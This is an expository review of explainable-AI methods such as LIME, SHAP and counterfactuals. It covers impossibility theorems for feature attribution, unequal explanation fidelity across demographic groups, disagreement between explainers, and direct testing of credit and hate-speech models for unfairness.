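The doctor is unsure about the patient, but an applicant or an auditor is often unsure about the model, and the proof does not apply in that case. For example, two lenders can refuse the same applicant under different rules. LIME would query each lender's model on altered versions of the application and could return different weights. Those weights contain information that the application and the refusal do not, so even an ideal reasoner would want to see them.

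The proof assumes that the explanation is independent of the unknown state, given the input and the prediction. This is reasonable if the state is a disease, but not if it is the model's own rule. One example from Guo and colleagues is of the second kind, because someone has to judge, partly from a model's internal features, whether its developers trained it on toxic comments. The result that explanations add nothing therefore applies to explanations meant to help an expert decide a case. It is much less relevant to fairness and accountability, where people are investigating the model.

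### Better for every purpose

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell identified the conditions under which one signal is at least as good as another for every decision. In Blackwell's order, V₁ is at least as informative as V₂ if R(V₁) ≥ R(V₂) for every utility function. This holds exactly when someone could produce V₂ from V₁, perhaps by adding random noise, without further information about the state. For example, a sharp X-ray is at least as informative as a blurred copy because anyone with the sharp one could make the copy.

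Most pairs of signals are not related in this way, and two explanations of the same decision can easily be unrelated too. Suppose outsiders don't know whether the favoured postcode is worth 10 points or none, or whether the threshold is 50 or 55, and all four combinations are equally likely. For the refused applicant who earns 42 thousand and lives outside that postcode, a counterfactual for income would be "earn 8 more" or "earn 13 more", which reveals only the threshold. SHAP would give the postcode a value of −5 or 0, which reveals only the points.

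| Explanation | Chance of judging correctly whether 8 more is enough | Chance of judging correctly whether the postcode counts |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual for income | 100% | 50% |
| SHAP values for the score | 50% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The applicant should prefer the counterfactual and the auditor should prefer SHAP. Neither explanation can be computed from the other, so neither is better for every purpose. To serve both people, the lender would have to send something from which both answers can be derived. The full rule would be enough, but people cannot read the full rule of a real black-box model.

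Nobody can test an explanation on every possible decision, but Guo and colleagues point out that when the state has only two values, it is enough to compare signals at every threshold probability for switching from one action to the other. In the biopsy example, this means trying every value of ε. The threshold varies in practice because doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. An explainer that does best at ε = 0.5 may do worse at 0.1, so a developer who has tested only one threshold cannot claim that the explainer is generally more informative.

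### Attributions that reveal nothing about nearby changes

SHAP did well in the auditor's task because the lender's score is a weighted sum. For more flexible models, it can be no better than a coin toss at answering some very ordinary questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every attribution method with two properties:

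- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction for this input and the average prediction over a reference population.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained.

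Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. Someone sees the attributions and has to choose between two claims about the model near a particular input, for instance that a slightly higher income raises the score or that it lowers it. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict among all the models for which the first claim is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second claim. Anyone can get 0.5 for both by tossing a coin, or 1 and 0 by always choosing the first claim. The theorem states that

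specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for any way of reading the attributions. No reading is guaranteed to beat guessing.

A small example shows why. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, and half of the reference population earns 32 thousand and half earns 52. Here are two possible models, with straight lines between the points:

| Income | 32 | 37 | 42 | 47 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under model A | 25 | 37 | 42 | 47 | 47 |
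| Score under model B | 47 | 47 | 42 | 37 | 25 |

Both models give an applicant who earns 42 a score of 42, and both have an average score of 36 over the reference population, so any complete method must give income an attribution of +6. Yet earning 5 thousand more would increase the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. The attribution depends on how the model scores people who earn 32 and 52, which need not be related to how it behaves around 42. The proof generalises this example by constructing, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, a model that has both. Linearity allows the same construction for one feature among many.

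The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously, that some of the reference population lie outside the range of interest, and that the model come from a family flexible enough to bend there. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The theorem doesn't cover weighted sums, which are too inflexible and which most attribution methods describe correctly.

Where the conditions hold, we cannot infer from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a zero attribution that the model ignores the feature. People do draw these inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

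Attributions can often be wrong even in very simple models, so the problem is not limited to the worst cases that specificity and sensitivity measure, or to unusual examples like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and prove that under mild conditions the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the reference population has an average x of 0 and an average x² of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the true slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time.

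They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For a sample of inputs, they checked whether they could tell from the attributions which direction of change would raise the prediction, and whether the model was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and the model's plain slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, no method did much better than chance. These experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem is that the problem affects trained models, though they used standard research datasets and small changes to single features.

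### Asking the model directly

The user in the example could have settled the question with one query, because model A gives someone who earns 47 thousand a score of 47 and model B gives them 37. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then querying the model at the inputs that bear on it.

They work out the cost for one question, whether a feature affects the output at all within a range of width δ. The test tries n random values of the feature and reports an effect if any of them moves the output noticeably. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a known rate L. By their formula, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect of size ε with probability

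1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries give a detection rate of 92 percent. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 queries. A computer can often run that many, but testing every combination of pixels in an image would be infeasible.

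Direct queries suit developers and auditors, who usually have access to the model and can say what they are looking for. Someone refused a loan usually has to rely on the lender's explanation, so the theorem makes it more important for the lender to say which question that explanation answers.

### An explanation fits one neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why methods disagree so often. They show that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and a common version of SHAP, all fit a weighted sum to the black box around one input. The methods differ in how they generate nearby inputs and how they measure error. Some add a little random noise to every feature, while others switch whole features off, which is a much larger change.

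The main theorem concerns any simple model g used to explain a black box f. Let d be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any model of the simple kind could achieve. Then for every g that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. This follows from the definition of d, because g must be wrong by at least d on some input, and any neighbourhood that includes that input will do.

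For example, a straight line could be used to explain f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1. The best line overall is the constant 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5, so d = 0.5. Near 0.9, the line 1.8x − 0.81 is better because it is almost exact there, but at −0.9 it gives −2.43 when the true value is 0.81. If f were itself a straight line, d would be zero and one explanation could be right everywhere. Han and colleagues allow this exception, which requires the simple family to contain the black box.

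The theorem guarantees a failure somewhere, possibly at inputs that nobody cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP can fail at the very input it is meant to explain, which is more troubling. But the theorem of Han and colleagues covers far more methods, and it matters whenever two purposes concern different neighbourhoods. For example, a developer worried about measurement error wants to know the effect of tiny changes to every feature, while an applicant wants to know the effect of a large change to one or two. A weighted sum that is right for the developer is not guaranteed to be right for the applicant.

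Han and colleagues saw this in tests on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national health and economic data. They altered the features that each method ranked as unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set the features to zero, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added noise instead, the best methods were the model's plain slope and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over noisy copies of the input. Whoever chooses the test can therefore determine which methods rank best.

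They suggest a minimum standard that an explainer should return the black box's weights if the black box is itself a weighted sum. For continuous features, the versions of LIME and SHAP that switch features off don't meet this standard, because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For our refused applicant, they would give 42 for income and 0 for the postcode. The postcode gets 0 because the applicant lives outside the favoured area, which hides the ten points that applicants inside it receive.

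### Advice that works and advice that is consistent

Counterfactuals avoid some of these problems because they state a change that really does alter the decision. They have a different weakness. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider two demands:

- Recourse sensitivity: the explanation points in a direction in which the person can reach an acceptable result without moving further than they are able to. If no acceptable result is within reach, the explanation can be anything.
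- Continuity: a very small change in the input makes only a very small change in the explanation, so nearly identical people get nearly identical advice.

They prove that for some models, even simple ones, no explanation meets both. In one of their examples, a website accepts a profile photo only if the person is much lighter or much darker than the background. Let x be the difference in brightness between the two. Suppose the site accepts a photo if x² ≥ 1, and a user can change x by at most 1.

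Someone at x = 0.1 can reach 1 by moving up 0.9, but would have to move down 1.1 to reach −1, so the advice must be to go up. For the same reason, the advice at x = −0.1 must be to go down. If the advice is a number φ(x), positive for up and negative for down, then φ is positive for every x between 0 and 1 and negative for every x between −1 and 0. If φ is continuous, φ(0) must be 0. But someone at x = 0 has recourse, because they can reach either 1 or −1, and advice of 0 gives them no direction. So no continuous φ can give a direction to everyone who has recourse.

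The conflict depends on how far people can move. If the limit were 0.9, nobody strictly between −0.1 and 0.1 could get their photo accepted. The advice there could be anything, so φ could pass smoothly through zero. Oddly, giving people more options creates the problem. If the limit were 1.5, everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 could get accepted by moving in either direction, but the explainer must choose one direction for each person, so its advice would have to flip abruptly somewhere in that range.

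Fokkema and colleagues also tested explanation methods on real photos. For one rejected photo, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave the same value to every pixel. A user who followed any of these explanations would make the whole photo lighter or darker without changing its contrast, and would be rejected again.

A nearest counterfactual always provides recourse when recourse is available, so it must sometimes break continuity, which happens where two different changes are equally short. Exact ties are very rare, but people close to a tie may not be, and the instability that Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues described can arise there. Two nearly identical people could get different advice that is correct for each of them, but if they compared it, they might reasonably suspect that the lender had treated them arbitrarily. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority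 when it conflicts with continuity. That seems right for the individual, but an auditor would still have to explain why such similar people got different advice.

The conflict does not arise for models in which every mixture of two acceptable inputs is also acceptable, because there is then always a single nearest acceptable input, and it moves without jumps as the applicant's details change. A rule that requires a minimum income, or a minimum for any weighted sum of continuous features, has this property. The photo check does not, because the average of a very light and a very dark background may match the person exactly.

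For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest having the explainer return every direction that works instead of just one. With a limit of 1.5, users at −0.1 and 0.1 would both see "lighter or darker". As x moves away from zero, one of the options eventually drops out, but near neighbours always have at least one in common. With a limit of 1, the list helps less, because only a user at exactly zero has both options and those on either side still get opposite advice. But the list still includes everything that works, so nobody has to wonder why the explainer returned one option and not another.

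An explanation can also describe the decision with a more abstract feature. The advice "increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected photo and never flips. The user then has to work out how to do it, which is easy with a photo but might be very hard with a credit score. The theorem concerns explanations in terms of the original inputs, but people often explain things to each other in other terms.

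### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Continuity compares two people under one model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compare many models trained on the same data. Training usually involves random choices, such as which rows of data each decision tree sees, so a second run may produce a slightly different model. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, for which people often use the average size of the SHAP values, and define three properties:

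- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties.

Completeness here has nothing to do with the property of the same name that SHAP satisfies. (Caraker and colleagues also describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

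The proof takes four lines. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are closely related, and that income has the larger attribution in the model from one training run while the ratio has the larger attribution in the model from another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

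Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The full project contains 305 theorems, and the checking exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. The central result uses no axioms apart from its hypothesis that different training runs can reverse the order of two features. So the proof is correct, and how widely the result applies depends on how often that hypothesis is true.

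For two features to swap places in an importance ranking, they must be about equally important as well as correlated. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, one with a correlation of 0.86, and none of them changed order. In artificial credit data, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped places only 8 percent of the time. It is less clear how similar in importance the features must be. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 in their true effects, the reversal rate was 48 percent in one of their simulations and zero in another.

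They also surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each and looked for pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 that changed order in more than 10 percent of the runs. They found at least one such pair in 52 datasets, or 68 percent. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

These figures show that reversals are common, but one unstable pair is enough to count a whole dataset as unstable, even if the pair is unimportant and the dataset has thousands of others. With only 20 models, a pair that truly changes order 5 percent of the time has about a 7.5 percent chance of exceeding the cutoff, so a dataset with many correlated pairs may well contain one that does so by luck. Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound because their test could miss unstable pairs, but they don't allow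 for false positives. They put the test's power, its chance of detecting an unstable pair, at 32 percent in one place and 60 percent in another. The datasets come mostly from a benchmark collection, which may not resemble the data that companies use.

The proposed remedy is to give up completeness by training perhaps 25 models, averaging their attributions, and reporting a tie when two features are too close to separate. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, this cut the reversal rate among related features from about 19 percent to about 4 percent.

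### One model or a way of making models

Caraker and colleagues conclude that some fairness audits are a coin flip. Suppose an auditor ranks a model's features by SHAP and concludes that the model relies on a proxy if the proxy ranks above a legitimate feature. If the two features are correlated and equally important, each has an even chance of ranking higher in any given training run, so two auditors who each train their own model would disagree half the time.

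That is true of an audit of the training procedure, but a lender makes its decisions with a particular model, which is fixed once trained. Two auditors who examine that model with the same reference data and enough computing time will get the same SHAP values, and the ranking will be faithful to the model that refused the applicants. The lender can't excuse that model's decisions by pointing out that another training run might have produced a different model.

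Caraker and colleagues make the same distinction, between explaining a specific model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn, although their summary for regulators largely ignores it. The choice depends on the purpose:

| Question | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse this applicant? | The model that made the decision |
| Did the lender's decisions last year disadvantage a group? | The model or models in use last year |
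| Will the lender's training method tend to rely on a proxy? | Many models trained by that method |
| Is this feature an important cause of default in the world? | Causal evidence; attributions alone are not enough |

An average over 25 models would be a poor answer to the applicant, because 24 of them had nothing to do with the refusal, but a much better one for a regulator deciding whether to let the lender retrain its model every month. Instability can still matter to the applicant. In a simulation of 6,602 refused loan applicants, Caraker and colleagues found that 43 percent would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 equally plausible models. Each reason could be accurate for its own model, but a lender that had to justify its choice of model might struggle to explain why this applicant's main problem was salary and not bonus.

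The audit in the theorem is also weak, because a proxy's rank does not determine how much it disadvantages anyone. Without using a ranking, an auditor can change the proxy and see whether decisions change, or compare approval rates between groups. Retraining could change those results too, but the theorem does not show that it would make them no more reliable than a coin flip.

### Possible failures and likely ones

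Most of these theorems prove that a bad case exists, but not how often a doctor, borrower or auditor would encounter one. Measuring that would require a sample of models in actual use, the questions people ask about them, and the correct answers. The tests and surveys described above used public datasets and questions that the researchers chose. A bank that scores applicants with a simple weighted sum might never encounter the failures that Bilodeau and colleagues found in neural networks, while a hospital that classifies images might encounter them constantly.

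Worst cases matter most in the adversarial contexts that Bordt and colleagues describe, where a lender may have a reason to look for a worst case. With model B, for example, the lender could truthfully report "income: +6" even though a slightly higher income would lower the applicant's score.

The theorems limit what a single explanation can convey, so they do not rule out a single program, such as CERTIFAI, that gives different outputs to applicants, auditors and developers.

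## Computer experiments on explanations and fairness

Researchers often say that explanations will make AI fairer, but they mean different things by this. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) collected 175 papers from 2016 onwards that linked explanations to fairness, and sorted their statements into seven claims. The broadest is that explanations help achieve fairness, without specifying what kind or for whom. Three others are that explanations let people report whether a model is fair, find out why it is unfair, and make it fairer. The last three concern people's own sense of fairness. Explanations are supposed to inform it, make decisions seem fairer, and help people adjust a model to match it.

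None of the seven claims holds without conditions. The broadest is easy to refute, because an auditor needs no explainer to establish that a lender approves equal shares of two groups, and a lender could publish an unfair rule in full.

The claim about reporting matters most to people who audit models with explainers. Deck and colleagues found that some papers treat a low attribution for a protected attribute as a guarantee that the model gives every group the same share of good outcomes. That doesn't follow, because the model can rely on proxies for the attribute. A high attribution can also go with equal approval rates. If two groups differ in their average credit scores, a lender may have to consider group membership to approve the same share of each. Trying to fix a model by making it ignore a protected attribute can even backfire. Hateful language, for example, differs according to whom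 it targets, so a detector that ignores the target may mostly learn the patterns that apply to the majority.

Deck and colleagues think explanations can sometimes help people consider whether a model should use a feature, as long as those people bring their own moral standard. They ask anyone who claims a benefit to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who gains. Their survey is based on reading papers, but experiments can test some of the claims, for example whether an explanation that closely matches a model also shows how the model treats different groups.

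### How a disparity gets lost

*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024) sets out two common measures of how a model treats groups. Demographic parity requires the model to give a favourable prediction to the same share of each group. In lending, equalized odds requires the same approval rate for each group among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. Checking equalized odds therefore requires repayment records, while checking demographic parity requires only the decisions and group memberships. In the example with six applicants, the lender approves two of the three in group A and nobody in group B, so the demographic parity gap is 67 percentage points.

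Some explainers, including LIME, approximate the black box with a simpler model, called a surrogate. The surrogate makes its own predictions, so it has its own gap between groups. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, propose that a surrogate preserves fairness if its gap is close to the black box's. They add a similar test for individuals, in which changing a person's group should alter the surrogate's output by about as much as it alters the black box's.

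Surrogates can fail these tests without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues describe a model that accepts people from one group if they score above 6 and people from another if they score above 5. If the groups were the same size, an explainer that fits a single boundary would put it at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. When the group with the stricter rule made up 27 percent of the population, LIME put the boundary near 5, which was roughly right for the majority but about one point too low for the minority.

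The same thing can happen with our lender. Suppose an explainer keeps its output short by describing the lender in terms of income alone. Three income-only rules tie for the best match, each agreeing with the lender on four of the six applicants:

| Income-only rule | Correct in group A | Correct in group B | Gap in approvals under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve anyone who earns 40 or more | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
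| Approve anyone who earns 45 or more | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The two groups have identical incomes, so any rule based on income alone treats them identically, and the 67-point gap disappears. Matching four out of six decisions is poor fidelity, which might alert an auditor. But if nine in ten applicants belonged to group A, with the same spread of incomes, the rule "approve anyone who earns 40 or more" would match the lender's decision for 93 percent of applicants. It would still get the decision wrong for two in three people in group B and show no disparity.

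Dai and colleagues suggest changing LIME so that it penalizes any mismatch between the surrogate's gap and the model's. They tried this on a neural network trained on COMPAS data and called the results promising, though they offered the idea mainly to start a discussion. The program has to calculate the model's gap before it can apply the penalty, so whoever runs it could look at that gap directly. The method would therefore mainly benefit people who see only the explanation.

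### Fidelity that differs between groups

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the problem on four public datasets. On each, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. They explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They counted how often the explanation's classification matched the model's for people whose data was not used in training. They also calculated the mean error for each group, which is the average of the explanation's prediction minus the model's.

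These are their results for LIME and the neural network, in percentage points:

| Prediction | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from average fidelity | Average difference in fidelity between groups | Average difference in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
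| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

For one racial group in the law student data, LIME matched the network 21 points less often than it did overall. A developer who checked only average fidelity, which was above 85 percent for every model, would have had little reason to suspect this. The global surrogates also had shortfalls on that dataset, of 13.5 points for the additive model and 11.5 for the tree. When LIME explained the logistic regressions, neither kind of fidelity gap exceeded 2.4 points on any dataset, possibly because LIME's weighted sums suit such models.

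The group with the worst explanations was sometimes the majority. With two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall from the average equals the difference between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population. For LIME on the income data, the shortfall was 6.9 and the difference was 20.6, so the better-served group made up about a third of the people. The worse-served group was therefore men, who make up about two-thirds of that dataset.

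SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but this was guaranteed because its attributions add up to the model's prediction. It therefore scores perfectly on any test of whether the explanation reproduces that prediction. Such a test cannot detect the failures that Bilodeau and colleagues found, where the attributions add up correctly but still point the wrong way. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to a subset of features, as people often do to keep explanations readable, gaps appeared, and LIME's gaps grew too.

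A difference in fidelity between groups does not by itself show that an explanation misrepresents fairness. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, for two groups, the surrogate's gap in demographic parity minus the black box's gap equals the difference between the groups' mean errors. The proof is to write each surrogate prediction as the black box's prediction plus an error, average within each group and subtract. For example, the rule "approve anyone who earns 45 or more" has the same fidelity in both groups, but it wrongly refuses one in three applicants in group A and wrongly approves one in three in group B. The mean errors are −33 and +33 points, and their difference cancels the black box's entire 67-point gap.

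The income data show the reverse. LIME's fidelity differed by more than 20 points between men and women, but the mean errors differed by only 0.8, so its errors must have been small or have largely cancelled out. By the theorem, LIME would have misstated the difference between the sexes in average predictions by less than a point, even though it gave many more men than women an explanation that got their own decision wrong. Because an explainer can do well on either measure and badly on the other, someone who wants explanations to be equally good for every recipient should compare fidelity, and someone who wants to detect a disparity should compare mean errors.

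Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies. In one, they trained LIME's surrogates twice, giving extra weight the second time to the examples the surrogates had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, although gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. Training the decision trees on equal numbers from each group helped little, and in one case made the gap much larger. Making the black box itself fairer did more, reducing the tree's average difference in fidelity on the law school data from 7.4 points to 0.8. But another measure of fidelity, based on how well the tree reproduced the network's ranking of people, still differed by 7 points.

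They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and estimated that unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions a year among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to American law schools. This estimate is only rough, because its assumptions about how explanations sway people come from studies of a different task. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) traces the gaps in LIME to properties of both the data and the model, but it does not test other explainers or cases where a hidden factor affects both the protected attribute and the outcome.

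### How much explainers disagree

An auditor who doubts one explainer might run several and see whether they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, the order of those features, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers.

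Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these concerns. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. They compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on the model's slope, using data on defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs.

On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the explanation methods agreed fairly well about which features were in the top five but much less about their order. The agreement on the top five is partly an artefact of the dataset having only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71 percent on average. The order is more informative, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants.

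Disagreement was worse for the news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words appeared in the same position in both rankings. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the image or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were essentially unrelated.

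Much of this follows from what the methods measure. Krishna and colleagues found that the plain slope agreed with SmoothGrad, and that slope times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but that the two pairs disagreed with each other. The theory of Han and colleagues predicts this division. For our refused applicant, the first pair would rank postcode above income and the second would reverse the order, and both rankings are correct. A vote among explainers would not help, because the result would depend on how many methods of each kind someone included.

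Krishna and colleagues asked people who work with explainers how they resolve conflicts between explanations. In 86 percent of the responses, people described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no idea.

Later studies found disagreement even with a single explainer. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses only SHAP and finds that it can give different attributions for different types of model even when they make the same predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports substantial differences between repeated runs of SHAP, including for a credit refusal that the model predicted with high confidence. The runs used 100 background samples, as SHAP's own tutorials often do. The explainer's randomness caused more of the disagreement than differences between models did on larger datasets, but less on smaller ones. More computing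 time should reduce the share caused by randomness, but a lender that ran SHAP only once could not tell whether its "main reason" would change on a second run.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that counterfactuals also differ significantly, even between very similar search methods. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that this isn't necessarily a defect, since different counterfactuals can suit different settings. That is reasonable for applicants, who can pick the easiest change, but it doesn't tell an auditor which counterfactual to use when comparing groups.

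*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes an exception. For 27 models of wine quality, all about equally accurate, LIME named the same most important feature on virtually every test input. The paper suggests that the data were simple enough for every model to learn the same pattern. But it also notes that SHAP found more variation between models than LIME did, so LIME may have hidden real differences.

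*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that developers can also train a model so that explainers agree about it. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, which is sensible because agreement is weak evidence about fairness. If two explainers both attributed our lender's decisions to income alone, they would agree perfectly and both miss the ten points.

### Testing the decisions instead

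Disagreement between explanations is harmless, or even useful, in what Bordt and colleagues call cooperative contexts. A developer who sees five explanations of a faulty prediction can investigate all five. In adversarial contexts, such as a contested refusal, the same disagreement lets the lender choose which explanation to give. Bordt and colleagues trained a typical black-box model on German credit data and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual, with nothing in the data to determine which one the lender should send.

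Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but SHAP could explain them quite differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression. Researchers also trained one classifier on real breast cancer records and another on the same records with random labels. The first was 96 percent accurate and the second had learned nothing about cancer, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both classifiers correctly, but a plausible-looking explanation doesn't show that the model is any good.

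Bordt and colleagues compare explaining a model's decision to clustering, where a computer sorts data into groups without knowing the right answer. One can rule out absurd groupings, but there is often no fact about which of two sensible ones is more correct. Likewise, they say, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision that an explanation method could find. That claim is a little too strong for some questions. There is a definite answer to whether an extra eight thousand would have secured the loan, or whether a different postcode would have changed the decision. But there is no unique answer to how much each feature contributed until someone specifies a comparison.

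Bordt and colleagues then consider what an outside examiner could do. Even to check that the lender's explanations relate to its model, the examiner must be able to submit test applications and see the decisions. But an examiner with that access could measure approval rates directly on data they choose, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanations are redundant. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could confirm that the lender had implemented SHAP properly, but not that SHAP was the right choice. A recipient without such access is worse off, because one person with one explanation cannot detect that it is untruthful, as Deck and colleagues report. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be manipulated to make an unfair model look fair.

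Souverain and Égré built FairDream, a tool that lets people with no training in data science test a model directly for disparities between groups. It checks every feature and issues an alert if the model selects one group much less often than another. With American census data from 1994, it flagged a disparity in predicted high incomes between people under 29 and people aged 29 to 37. But 4 percent of the younger group and 24 percent of the older one actually earned more than $50,000, so the alert alone could not show that the model was unfair. Souverain and Égré therefore use demographic parity to find disparities but prefer equalized odds as the standard for correcting them.

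One objection to Bordt and colleagues is that an examiner has to know what to test. FairDream checks features one at a time, but a disparity could come from a combination of features, and a model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. An explanation can narrow the search, as "postcode: −5" does for our lender. Dai and colleagues add that people who rely on explanations may lack the information that direct tests require.

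In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this reply, along with evidence of its limits. They studied language models that decide whether an online comment is hate speech. To measure unfairness, they swapped the words that identify a group, such as "black" and "white", and recorded how much the model's confidence in its verdict changed. They then applied 16 variants of attribution methods to the original comments and checked whether a high attribution for the group words predicted a large change in confidence.

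The better explanation methods helped identify unfair verdicts. One test used 4,000 verdicts on comments that mentioned race and flagged the half with the highest attributions for group words. On a scale of 100, the average unfairness was 5.02 in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest, so the flagged half contained about 98 percent of the measured unfairness. A filter like this would help an auditor who has time to read only some of the comments.

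The methods that worked best either deleted the word and observed the change, or measured how strongly the word affected the output while ignoring the direction. Methods that also had to get the direction right did much worse, which fits Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that attributions are poor guides to direction. Wang and colleagues also found that the methods most faithful to the model were not necessarily the best at detecting bias. A faithful explainer may therefore be unsuitable even for a task as narrow as finding biased predictions.

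Explanations did much worse at choosing between models. Wang and colleagues ranked models by their average attribution to group words, and separately by a direct test that swapped those words in a few hundred validation comments. The direct test put one family of models in exactly the right order, and no attribution method consistently matched it. The explanations also often took more computing. Wang and colleagues think that training a model to be less biased also changes how attributions behave, so attributions can be compared within a model but not between models. This matters for any lender that wants to show a regulator that its new model is fairer than the old one.

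Direct measurements have limits too. When Wang and colleagues tried to predict which models would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates, neither the explanations nor the direct measurements did better than chance. The validation sets had only 200 to 500 comments, which may have been too few to measure such gaps reliably.

The study doesn't show how well explanations uncover biases that nobody suspects, because the researchers supplied the list of group words. Once an auditor has that list, swapping "black" for "white" takes one extra query per comment and measures the unfairness directly. An explainer would be much more valuable if it picked out a surname or a dialect word that the auditor had not thought to swap. Even then, the auditor would have to change the word and check whether the model's output changed before accusing anyone of discrimination.

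### Explanations that language models write themselves

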